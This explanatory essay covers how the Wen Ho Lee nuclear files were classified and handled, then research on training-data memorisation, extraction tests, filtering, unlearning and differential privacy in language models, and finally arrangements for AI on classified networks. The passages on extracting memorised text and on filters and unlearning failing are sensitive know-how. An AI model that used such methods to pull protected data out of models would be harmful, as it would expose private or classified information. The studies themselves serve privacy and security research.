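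In all, 15 of the 19 archives were Secret and four were Confidential. Nothing was Top Secret.

These levels apply to whole archives, not to each file inside them. File 10, for example, was a Secret archive that contained Code A's libraries for managing memory and drawing graphics. It also contained material from File 1, which was itself Secret, so the indictment doesn't show whether the memory manager was Secret. An archive can even be Secret without containing any Secret files, because reviewers can also classify a combination of files.

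### What the levels reveal about each part

File 3 is the clearest evidence on input decks because it contained nothing else, so whatever made it Secret was in the decks. Not all decks are Secret, though. The deck in File 17 has its own level, Confidential, and it sets up a class of primaries, whereas the decks in File 3 have "specific weapon details". The department's 1997 guide to nuclear assembly systems also distinguishes specified weapons from weapons in general, which may explain the difference. File 9 was Secret and held four decks for a class of primaries, but it also held a deck for Code K, the yield program with factors fitted to nuclear tests, and that deck could account for the file's level.

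Files 8 and 11 provide similarly clear evidence on source code. Code H can be used to study the implosion of a primary, yet it was only Confidential, so a weapons code can be less sensitive than a deck that describes a weapon. It was still classified, which is evidence against the claim that the algorithms are simply open. The indictment doesn't explain why Code H was Confidential when Code A was Secret. The two codes might differ in their physics, accuracy or built-in constants.

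Code C, which compares the results of weapon tests with calculated predictions, fits the common summary best. The indictment describes its complete source code as unclassified, but Tape N had a secret input file for it, containing experimental data and simulation results for a specific modern primary. The indictment still withholds the program's name, as the 1994 rule on the use of unclassified codes would require.

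File 19 is the most useful archive for data because the indictment grades two of its tables individually. The equation of state and the opacity table were each Secret, even without a solver or input deck. File 5 shows that other tables of these two kinds were unclassified, although the indictment doesn't identify the materials. File 7 held equations of state and opacities described as "classified", along with neutron cross sections that weren't given that label. The omission is what one would expect after the releases of nuclear data between 1946 and 1961, but it doesn't establish that the cross sections were unclassified.

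The routines in File 13 could read and manipulate tables of equations of state and opacities. They were unclassified, even though many of the tables they could read were classified. File 1 had routines for a similar job, but the indictment does not give them a separate classification level. Results can also be classified. The three images in File 12 were drawn from a simulation and were Confidential.

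### The label on the files when Lee copied them

None of the 19 archives had a Secret or Confidential label when Lee copied them. His lawyers Holscher, Cline and Hollander (2000) pointed out in *Renewed Motion of Dr. Wen Ho Lee for Pretrial Release* that a prosecution exhibit listed all of them as PARD ("protect as restricted data"). Broad (2000) reported in the New York Times article *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified* that officials assigned the higher levels only after the laboratory had fired Lee in March 1999.

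PARD was a rule for handling computer data that nobody had reviewed. The Department of Energy's glossary applied it to numerical data "not readily recognized as classified or unclassified", because there was so much output and little of it was likely to be secret. The Associated Press's *Evidence suggests material downloaded by Lee was not classified* (2000) traces the rule to the Atomic Energy Commission. In the early decades of weapons computing, scientists produced more printouts than they could lock in their safes. Bob Clark, who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos until 1995, described PARD as a way around rules that he and his colleagues found too restrictive.

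Scientists could leave PARD printouts on their desks overnight, and they didn't have to account for each one when they destroyed it. A former weapons designer told Broad that some of his printouts had once blown out of an open laboratory window. But PARD material had to stay on secure premises, and moving it to an unsecured computer was illegal. On the laboratory's secure computers, each kind of data had a number: 3 for unclassified, 5 for PARD, 6 for Confidential and 9 for Secret.

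Restricted Data are "born classified", whatever the label on the file, so the late grading does not mean that the information was unclassified when Lee copied it. Reno and Freeh insisted that its classification had not changed, and according to Broad, both sides agreed that the files contained nuclear secrets. Some people still concluded from the late grading that Lee had not copied anything classified. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report on suspected espionage, misleadingly describes the information as "not classified at the time".

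The label mattered more for proving Lee's intent. Of the 59 counts, 39 were under the Atomic Energy Act and required proof that he meant to injure the United States or help another country. A jury might have found such intent harder to believe because the laboratory itself had protected the files at level 5.

His lawyers also argued that PARD files, by definition, contained a low density of potentially classified data. That reasonably describes a thousand pages of printed numbers, but not an input deck, which may be short and consist largely of dimensions, or source code, which isn't output. Clark told the Associated Press that the rule was meant for paper and that people had extended it "inappropriately" to electronic files. So while the PARD label on File 3 is good evidence that nobody had reviewed the decks, it is weak evidence that they were harmless.

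### "Crown jewels" and the open literature

At hearings in December 1999 on whether to keep Lee in jail, Richard Krajcik, the deputy director of X Division, called the files the "crown jewels" of American nuclear design and compared the input decks to an "electronic blueprint". Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons program at Los Alamos, testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands.

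Lee's defence replied in April 2000 with a *Memorandum Concerning the Use, Relevance, and Admissibility of the Information*. The defence promised to prove that virtually all the information was in the open literature or could be derived from it, and that some files had flaws. It also planned to show that the files were hard to interpret without user manuals, which Lee had not copied, and that the input decks left out many details found in real blueprints.

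John Richter, a weapon designer who had worked at Los Alamos for 40 years and testified for Lee, was the most useful witness on how classification differed between the parts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Continuation of Oversight of the Wen Ho Lee Case* (2001) records his later evidence to senators. Richter called the codes "only slightly classified", because much of their physics is centuries old. He said the data files were classified because they covered heavy elements such as plutonium, and he called the input decks "truly classified". News reports had quoted him as saying that 99% of what Lee took was unclassified, but he explained that he meant only the codes.

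Younger agreed that much of the basic physics was public. He told the same Senate Judiciary Committee that the secret was the particular combination that gives an adequate approximation of a weapon's performance. No computer can include every detail, so designers have to know what they can safely leave out, and outsiders could waste a lot of time trying to find out. If he was right, a code could consist almost entirely of published equations and still contain an important secret. Richter's 99% is the unclassified share of a code, which is a poor guide to the value of the rest.

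The defence's point about manuals was weaker for some files than others. File 13 included an index describing the variables and data structures of Code G, which would provide some of the information found in a manual. The version of Code A in File 2 lacked some of the physics in the main version, but the indictment describes it as usable "as is" on ordinary workstations.

Richter accepted Younger's statement that some of the information in the data files could come only from nuclear tests. He doubted it would help an established nuclear power much, since China, for example, had been working on weapons since 1964 and probably already had a good idea of plutonium's equation of state. His argument is weaker for a country that has never tested a weapon.

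The dispute over the term "electronic blueprint" was partly about wording. Richter had seen one of the decks, which described the primary of the W88, a modern American warhead. The deck gave the dimensions but not the manufacturing processes, quality controls or surface finishes. He compared it to an incomplete recipe and guessed that the full documents for building such a weapon would fill about a foot of shelf space. Lee's lawyers noted that the real blueprints were in X Division's vaults and that Lee had never copied any. Neither side suggested that the dimensions of an American warhead should be public.

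The government's summary, *Nuclear Weapons Restricted Data Downloaded by Dr. Lee onto Portable Tapes* (Reno and Freeh, 2000), divided the material into input decks, data files and source codes. It put "test problems" and yield calculations under data files, although the indictment had limited that term to the properties of materials.

The experts disagreed most about how much the files would help another country. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, thought the files would have little or no effect on the nuclear balance if China obtained them. Walter Goad, another veteran of the laboratory, wrote that only a group already deep in weapons work could profit from them, and that they could "augment, not revolutionize" its efforts. He noted that astronomers and climate scientists had developed much of the necessary computing for their own purposes. Younger thought that a country without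 nuclear weapons might use the files to design a crude one without testing. Richter judged the effect on the United States to be "marginally harmful, at worst".

Lee's lawyers, Holscher and colleagues, also asked why none of the files were Top Secret if they really amounted to a complete design capability. The regulation at the time reserved that level for information such as detailed descriptions of critical design features that would let a country build or substantially improve a weapon. Secret applied to information "not sufficiently comprehensive" for Top Secret. When a senator asked Younger about this, he replied that officials considered Secret Restricted Data a high enough category, especially because access also required a Q clearance. He conceded that people could send such material through the mail.

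His answer doesn't really address the definition. A better reply is that the department graded the archives one at a time, while the prosecution's warnings were about the whole collection. Younger had spoken of the codes, databases and input file "combined" with someone who knew how to use them. Under the rules on association and compilation, the collection could warrant a higher level than any archive in it, but the indictment gives no level for it.

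### Why no trial tested the claims

Judge James Parker, who took over the case in June 2000, had to decide what evidence a jury could see. The Classified Information Procedures Act, which governs secret evidence in criminal trials, lets a judge settle this before trial. On August 1, in *Court Determinations and Order on First Notice of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (2000), Parker ruled that evidence of alleged flaws in the codes was relevant, as were a comparison of the decks with a blueprint and, within limits, prior publications. The prosecution and defence appeared to agree that most of the user manuals were relevant.

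The order gave the government two weeks to propose less sensitive substitutes for the secret evidence. It didn't decide whether the defence's claims were true or finally settle which evidence Lee could use. But the government now faced the prospect of revealing weapons information in open court to prove how sensitive it was. Reno and Freeh later said the order was a significant factor in their decision to settle.

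Parker also reconsidered whether Lee should stay in jail. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2000) of August 31, he called all the scientists credible and their opinions "radically divergent". He wrote that it was "no longer indisputable" that the missing tapes held crown jewels. Reno and Freeh objected that the defence's experts had conceded they had not reviewed the tapes. The opinion itself was originally Secret Restricted Data. The Department of Energy declassified it the next day, but the published copy has words missing from a passage about the names Lee gave his files.

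Parker ordered Lee's release on strict conditions, but an appeals court put the order on hold. Before it ruled, the two sides reached an agreement. Shortly before the plea, Lee revealed that he had copied the tapes. On September 13, 2000, he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information, and the government dropped the other 58. Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already spent in jail and apologized to him. Lee agreed to answer questions under oath, take a polygraph test and cooperate for a year.

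The offence Lee admitted required him to have acted wilfully, knowing that he was breaking the law, but it did not require intent to harm the United States or proof that the files were Restricted Data. Only the Atomic Energy Act charges required that proof. The defence had also asked Parker to strike the classification levels from the indictment, but he left that motion for later and never had to rule on it. The levels in the table are therefore the government's own grades, which no jury examined.

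### Changes to the handling rules

Some of the rules had begun to change before the indictment. Los Alamos put its open and secure file systems on separate networks in 1995. A laboratory spokesman quoted by Broad said the Department of Energy had also moved to eliminate PARD before the Lee case, and the department set a deadline of June 30, 2002. A computer security manual that the department issued in August 1999 still had a section on PARD (Department of Energy, 1999).

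A different incident led to tighter controls on portable media. In June 2000 the department discovered that two computer disks of weapons information, which belonged to its emergency response teams, were missing from Los Alamos. The disks turned up later, but that month the energy secretary announced six new measures, according to *Nuclear Security* (2001), a report by GAO (then called the General Accounting Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Staff had to record everyone who entered or left vaults containing weapon designs. Laboratories had to inventory removable media and encrypt high-volume media that held certain kinds of secret. Sandia and Los Alamos could not encrypt everything, because the National Security Agency had not approved software for all their systems.

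An inventory might not have caught Lee's tapes, since it covers only the media that a laboratory knows about. Limiting each employee's access would address that problem more directly, but GAO found little progress on such limits. At one Los Alamos vault, 250 people had access to about 50,000 documents, although only about 25 used the vault regularly. The department defended such broad access in X Division by saying that all the documents rested on the same weapons physics.

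The department was also preparing an access category called Sigma 16, for complete weapon designs and for "aggregations of design information" that gave comprehensive insight into American weapons. It would apply to Secret and Confidential documents as well as Top Secret ones, so it could have covered a collection like Lee's, which had no Top Secret files. The work had begun almost eight years before GAO's report, so the Lee case did not prompt it. In 1997 officials had proposed stricter protection for 137 topics, but the cost deterred them, and they pursued the smaller Sigma 16 scheme instead. The department established Sigma 16 in early 2002, according to a later update to GAO's *Nuclear Security*, but it isn't among the active categories in the Department of Energy's current order.

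In 2004 Los Alamos moved its classified disks and other removable media into 19 central vaults. It cut the number of people with direct access to them by 99%, to about 50, and the number of items from 80,000 to 20,000.

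## What a trained model keeps of its training data

The government could assign a classification level to each of Wen Ho Lee's files because a reviewer could read each one. Nobody can read a neural network's weights that way, so researchers generally have to run the model and see what it produces to find out whether the weights contain a particular document, table or fact.

### How training changes the weights

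Training works much like the calibration of a weapons code. In the invented program with one constant fitted to two tests, least squares gave c = 1.3. A training program gets there without solving for c. It starts from an arbitrary value, such as 0, and repeatedly moves c a little in the direction that reduces the squared error:

new c = c − 0.01 × (40c − 52)

The bracket is the derivative of the squared error, and 0.01 sets the step size. The first three steps give c values of 0.52, 0.83 and 1.02, and the tenth gives 1.29.

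Developers train a language model in the same way, with billions of weights. The training program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave the actual next token, the larger the error, and the program adjusts the weights to make that token more likely in that context. The program adjusts many of the same weights again for the next passage, so no weight corresponds to a single document.

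A model can reduce the error by storing a passage word for word, or by storing a fact, such as a person's birthplace, which helps with every sentence that mentions it. General skills like grammar and arithmetic also reduce the error, and they work on text that nobody has written before. A single answer may not show which of these produced it. For example, a model that correctly states 2 to the power of 100 may have memorized the number or calculated it (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025, *How much do language models memorize?*).

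A model can keep a fact without keeping its exact wording. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted made-up biographies into the training data of a series of models. Some models saw identical copies of each biography, while others saw paraphrases. The models that saw only paraphrases could still supply the personal details. When a biography appeared many times and the question gave only the person's name, the larger of these models did better than its counterpart trained on identical copies. Varied wording seems to make a fact easier for the model to use, even if the model can't recite any one version.

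### How much the weights can hold

Morris and colleagues measured memorization as compression. A token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities takes 11 bits to record. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, anyone who has the model needs only 1 bit to record it, so the model supplies the other 10.

The researchers trained small models, with about 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random strings of 64 tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can reduce the number of bits needed to encode them only by memorizing them. As the researchers added more strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For real text, they used a reference model to estimate how much of each passage was predictable without memorization, and counted only the saving beyond that.

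The measured capacity depends on the model and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar test on another family of models, which stored only about 0.8 bits per weight. Both results are the most that researchers got a model to store, so the true capacity may be higher. The only firm upper limit is the file size, typically 16 bits per weight. In the earlier test, doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the measured capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

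Capacity matters very differently for a huge public corpus and a small specialist one. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, and each token of text carries 3 bits that general knowledge of the language can't predict. (The 3 bits and the specialist corpus are invented. The model and the public corpus match an example that Morris and colleagues use.)

| | Public corpus | Specialist corpus |
|---|---|---|
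| Tokens, not counting repeats | 15 trillion | 100 million |
| Times the model sees each one | 1 | 100 |
| Information to store | 45 trillion bits | 300 million bits |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per weight | 28.8 billion bits | 28.8 billion bits |
| Largest share the model could store | 0.064% | All of it, in about 1% of the capacity |

Repeating the specialist corpus a hundred times gives the training program a hundred chances to store the text, though it adds no new information. If a developer mixed the two corpora, the specialist text would make up less than 0.1% of the training data, but the model would still have the capacity to store every word of it.

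Capacity sets only an upper limit on what a model stored. The model in the first column may have stored much less than 0.064% of the public text word for word, and the one in the second may have kept only part of the specialist corpus. The limit also doesn't show which passages a model stored, so researchers have to test for particular texts.

### Testing for particular texts

An extraction test gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it continues with the original words, or calculates how likely that is. A membership test tries to determine only whether a text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well.

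In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least one in a thousand. The test is strict because even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts.

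Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, was the main exception. On average, only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection were extractable, but the model had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book. It had memorized less than 0.4% of another novel, *Sandman Slim*.

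A low average is therefore poor evidence about any one document. Storing a 100,000-token novel at 3 bits per token would take about a millionth of this model's capacity.

Morris and colleagues doubt that extraction proves memorization, since a capable model can also complete text it has never seen. In their experiments on deduplicated data, extraction from large training sets was no more successful than extraction from unseen text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) agree that a match alone proves little, but they use controls to separate memorization from ordinary prediction. They tested the model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar ones written later. With 10 tokens missing, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages, but their test would also flag about 1.8% of the later ones, so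 about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens missing, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

The two groups also studied different kinds of text. Morris and colleagues studied average passages that appeared once, while the other group studied popular novels, which probably appear online in many copies and quotations.

The 2026 study then compared books in Llama's training data with later books by the same authors. By this standard, the 70-billion-weight model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Much of the rest was far more likely than comparable unseen prose but still had almost no chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts a second, extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about seven times the age of the universe. Repeated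 attempts would therefore never recover such a passage for someone who lacks the text, although anyone who already has it can calculate the probability and show that the model memorized the passage.

To measure the effect of repetition, Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens and inserted test passages between 0 and 256 times. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. A passage repeated a given number of times was generally memorized less strongly in the larger corpus, and the larger model needed fewer copies to memorize a text. The final model had not retained passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while those that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than passages spread throughout.

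Membership tests followed the same pattern. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.54 for book passages that the largest model had seen once, between 0.72 and 0.81 after 16 copies, and nearly 1 after 64. These results make the specialist corpus in the table a realistic worry, although the experiment didn't include a corpus of that size.

Developers also test their own models for memorized text. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found about 24 times as much approximate copying as exact copying, so a test for exact matches alone would miss most of the copying. The report denies in a footnote that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. Cooper and co-authors argued in 2025 that memorized text must be encoded in the weights, since there is nowhere else it could be. The disagreement is partly about what "contain" means. No part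 of the weights file holds a readable sentence, but the same is true of many compressed files that people still say contain documents.

### Networks that replace tables and solvers

A network can also learn from numbers, and physicists already use such networks to replace parts of a simulation. Callow, Nikl and colleagues trained networks to predict equations of state for warm dense matter, a hot, compressed state between an ordinary solid and a plasma, in *Physics-enhanced neural networks for equation-of-state calculations* (2023). One network used only basic physical properties, while a more accurate kind also used the output of a simplified calculation of a single atom. The networks are meant for uses such as supplying data to fluid codes for laser fusion, where their weights would serve as a data library.

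*Equation of State at High Baryon Densities* (2026) describes a similar network for the matter that forms when heavy nuclei collide. Its developers have published the weights, and a fluid code can use them directly. Where they compared the network with a standard calculation, it was off by 0.6% on average and 2.2% at worst. It performs poorly at very low energy densities.

A user can get data out of such a network without an extraction test, by choosing a grid of temperatures and densities and recording the network's output at each point. This produces a new table that is close to the original, even if the weights hold none of its entries exactly.

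Other networks replace a solver. Calculating the mass and radius of a neutron star normally means solving equations for the star's internal structure. *A Bayesian investigation of the neutron star equation-of-state vs. gravity degeneracy* (2023) needed more than a million of these calculations, so it used networks that predict the mass and radius directly from the pressure at the star's centre and the strength of a change to Einstein's theory of gravity. The researchers trained separate networks for each of 20 equations of state.

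Each of those networks combines a solver with the data of one particular equation of state. A laboratory could delete the table from an ordinary program and publish the solver, but these weights contain no separate table that it could remove. *Machine Learning for Conservative-to-Primitive in Relativistic Hydrodynamics* (2021) tested a similar combination inside a fluid simulation. At every step, such a simulation must calculate the pressure from quantities like energy and momentum, usually by guessing a value, checking it against the equation of state and refining it until the numbers agree. A network can give the pressure in one calculation. *Machine learning-driven conservative-to-primitive conversion* (2024) did the same for an equation of state stored as a table.

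The engineer's network of 41 weights also combines a solver with its data. The models that Livermore trained on HYDRA's fusion simulations do the same on a much larger scale.

### Filtering, unlearning and differential privacy

The simplest way to keep something out of the weights is to remove it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main corpus. The models trained on filtered data scored no better than guessing on one version of a test of that knowledge, and did not appear to do worse on other subjects.

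Even after the researchers trained the filtered models further on some 300 million tokens about the missing subject, those models did much worse on the test than models that had relied on safeguards added after training.

But the filtered models could still use the information missing from their training data when it was in the prompt. This is a weakness if a model can search the web, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that it could also be useful. A company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and give the model access to it only for trusted users. This would restore some of the separation between a program and its data library.

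Filtering whole documents misses stray passages. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from fragments in supposedly English text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless test subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched one trained with about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, but even their largest model is small by current standards.

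Filters catch only what somebody has thought to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds them more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, and notes that they are expensive to run on large datasets and make mistakes. A filter for medicine can look for thousands of typical words, but it has much less to search for when the target is a single fact worded in an unexpected way.

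Unlearning is meant to remove something a model has learned without retraining it from scratch. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on the larger Hubble model and used each to remove half of a set of heavily repeated texts while keeping the other half. None succeeded, because the methods that weakened the target texts also damaged similar ones. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* that information about supposedly forgotten data could still be read from a model's internal signals with a simple calculation. A model may therefore stop giving an answer while its weights still hold much of the information needed to produce it.

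Differential privacy is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the program limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise to each step. For any possible outcome, such as a model that prints a certain sentence, the guarantee is

P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

where P means probability, and ε and δ are numbers that the developer chooses. Smaller values give more privacy. Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is small enough to ignore. Including one document can then make the outcome at most 1.11 times as likely. But if the data contain 100 copies of the document and the developer treats each as a separate example, the limit becomes e^10, or about 22,000 times. The guarantee is thus weakest for the repeated specialist corpus, unless the developer finds the copies or treats the whole corpus as one example.

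Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) was the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy when it came out. Its developers detected no memorization, but they acknowledge that it is less capable than models trained without differential privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) checked the factual statements in models' answers. On science topics, an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's statements were correct, compared with 50.4% for a Gemma 3 model of similar size. The two models probably differ in other ways, so privacy may not explain the entire gap. Some loss is expected, though, because weakening each document's influence also makes it harder for a model to learn facts that only a few documents mention.

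### Facts that were never in the data

Even a perfect filter removes only what the documents state. For example, towns A, B and C are at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 8) on a flat map, in kilometres, and an unnamed town is 5 km from each. The distances to A and B leave two possible positions, (3, 4) and (3, −4), and the distance to C rules out the second. A reader can work out the town's position from the three distances even if the filter has deleted every mention of that position.

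*Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a language model further, using only distances between known cities and one unnamed city. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. It had already learned about Paris in its original training, so it only had to infer that the unnamed city was Paris.

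Models often fail at apparently simpler combinations. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on facts about invented people, such as their birthdays and closest friends. The models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy but generally could not immediately give the birthday of someone's closest friend. Training on examples that combined facts helped the models answer new questions about the people in those examples, but never about anyone else. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces similar failures to the upper layers of the network, which had learned to turn the intermediate result into an answer rather than reason further with it. A change to the training method greatly reduced the problem.

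These are failures to answer in a single step. A model that can write out its reasoning can recall one fact, write it down and use it to find the next, so the tests are weak evidence of what a model can work out over several steps.

Scientific results that appeared after a model's training are a harder test. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) found that models which did well on established knowledge did poorly on newly published findings in biology, but it tested models that are now out of date. In the more recent *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), models correctly predicted some results that postdated their training. Models in both families tested found more new results as the researchers raised the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. Repetition, which greatly helps a model memorize a text,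 therefore seems to hinder discovery, and a developer who removed every duplicate to prevent copying might end up with a model that infers more.

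## How governments and AI companies now control architecture, data and weights

Because weights are hard to review, officials mostly control where a model runs, what data it can reach and who can copy it. The arrangements that had become public by December 2026 differ in what passes between classified networks and the outside world.

| Arrangement | What crosses the boundary | Runs on classified data? | Trained on classified data? | Who holds the resulting weights |
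|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos, from 2025 | Finished weights go in | Yes | No training announced | No new weights; OpenAI has the original and Los Alamos a copy |
| Anthropic's nuclear-content filter, 2025 | A list of warning signs comes out | No, it checks conversations with Claude | No such training announced | Anthropic |
| Chandler, a model shared by three weapons laboratories, 2025–2026 | Public weights go in, and updated weights pass between laboratories | Not announced | Trained on internal data, not publicly described as classified | The laboratories |
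| Pentagon training plan, reported in March 2026 | A copy of a company's model goes in | Yes, if the plan goes ahead | Yes, if the plan goes ahead | Not publicly settled |
| Pentagon agreements with seven companies, May 2026 | Finished models go in | Yes, on classified networks | No training announced | No new weights |

### Running a model on classified data

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. Los Alamos planned to move the machine to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia. By August the o3 model was running there, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed plutonium aging among the subjects it would help study. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear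 supercomputer* (2026) reports that the model now has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons.

*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a Vox passage saying that an OpenAI representative brought the model weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. The guards were presumably protecting OpenAI's property, since the model hadn't yet been exposed to the laboratory's secrets.

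Los Alamos announced that it would run o3, not that it would train it, and running a model doesn't change its weights. If the engineer asks her 41-weight network about a two-centimetre ball, the program calculates and prints a temperature without changing the 41 weights. Likewise, if a physicist puts a secret report into o3's prompt, the secret will be in the prompt, the computer's working memory, any saved log and possibly the answer, but not in the weights.

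Los Alamos could check whether the weights have changed by using a checksum, a short number that a program calculates from every bit of a file. If the checksum still matches the one from the day the briefcases arrived, the weights contain nothing new. By that reasoning, a year of weapons work would leave the laboratory's copy no more secret than OpenAI's original. The disks holding the copy may still be classified, because security officers generally treat storage attached to a classified computer as classified.

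A model's answers need more care than its weights because the model can combine two unclassified documents into a classified statement, and the user may not notice. OpenAI kept some influence over how the laboratories use its model. It promised to review selected use cases and to provide advice from its researchers with security clearances.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon made similar arrangements on a larger scale when it signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their models on its classified networks (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). It left out Anthropic because of a dispute over limits on military use. Outsiders struggle to learn the terms of such deals. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle 2026), which covers military contracts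 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

### Sharing a model without sharing the data

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each have data that they can't easily give to the others, so they trained one AI model, Chandler, together by exchanging weights (Sandia Lab News, *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, 2025).

The project started from models whose weights anyone can download. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) lists versions of Meta's Llama with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, and later a 30-billion-weight model from Nvidia. The team practised on about 2 billion tokens of public scientific papers, split three ways, to compare the shared model with one trained on all the papers in one place. It also assembled real laboratory data, including an initial set of about 150 million tokens at Sandia.

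The method is called federated learning. Each laboratory trains its own copy for a while, a program averages the copies, and every laboratory continues from the average. The one-constant program shows what this protects. Suppose three laboratories each have one secret measurement, y, and a solver's uncorrected answer, f. They all start with c = 0 and take one training step on their own data:

new c = c + 0.01 × 2f(y − fc)

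| Laboratory | Uncorrected answer f | Secret measurement y | New c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0.12 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 0.40 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.08 |

The average is 0.20, and all three laboratories continue from that value. Anyone who sees B's value of 0.40 and knows that f was 4 can work backwards to B's measurement: 0.40 / (0.01 × 2 × 4) = 5. Someone who sees only the average and knows all three uncorrected answers has one equation with three unknowns. Laboratory A knows its own measurement, so it has two unknowns. If only A and B had taken part, A could have calculated B's measurement exactly.

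Averaging gives some protection, but whoever does the averaging sees the separate values. For the larger models, the team used a central server, apparently at Sandia, to combine the copies. It also tried having a randomly chosen laboratory combine them. Working backwards is far harder with billions of weights and thousands of training steps between exchanges, but the laboratories still thought they needed rules. The executives in charge signed a memorandum of understanding covering data management and the transfer of weights.

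Sandia's initial dataset is 1.5 times the size of the hypothetical specialist corpus, and at the same 3 bits per token it would take up less than 2% of what an 8-billion-weight model can store. The team trained on public papers for only two passes, which makes word-for-word copying less likely than a hundred passes would. According to Sandia Lab News, how to keep the model from memorizing the data needs further research.

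Neither account describes the pilot's data as classified. If it were, sharing a model without the data would be harder to defend. A company protecting a proprietary report may be satisfied if nobody else gets a copy, but Restricted Data law protects information in any form, so a fact that another laboratory can get by questioning the model still counts as disclosed. Perhaps this matters less among three laboratories whose staff hold the same clearances, but they would still have to limit access to people who need to know the information for their work.

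### Plans to train on classified data

Si Hammond, a program director at NNSA, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need to train and repeatedly retrain models on its classified datasets. The main program for this work is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, to apply AI to scientific research. Seven of its first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to *Genesis is sold as AI for science* (Scoles, 2026). The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* includes a challenge on speeding up experiments, design and production for nuclear deterrence.

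Another challenge concerns the government's archive of old records, which Nuclear Engineering International describes as covering classified experiments and weapon tests as well as unclassified historical work. Much of it exists only on paper or film. The department wants AI to convert reports, images and drawings into "searchable, simulation-ready datasets", according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The proposal would link the records to past test results. It also includes automated meshing, which divides an object's shape into the small cells that a solver needs.

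For drawings of weapons, the product would be close to an input deck. Linking a drawing to a test result would give a developer both of the things needed to calibrate a code. The records are hard to use now partly because they are scattered. Bringing them together would make them much more useful to a thief, so the proposed access controls would protect a more sensitive collection than the filing cabinets hold now. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* points out that laboratories can also make new training data by running simulations.

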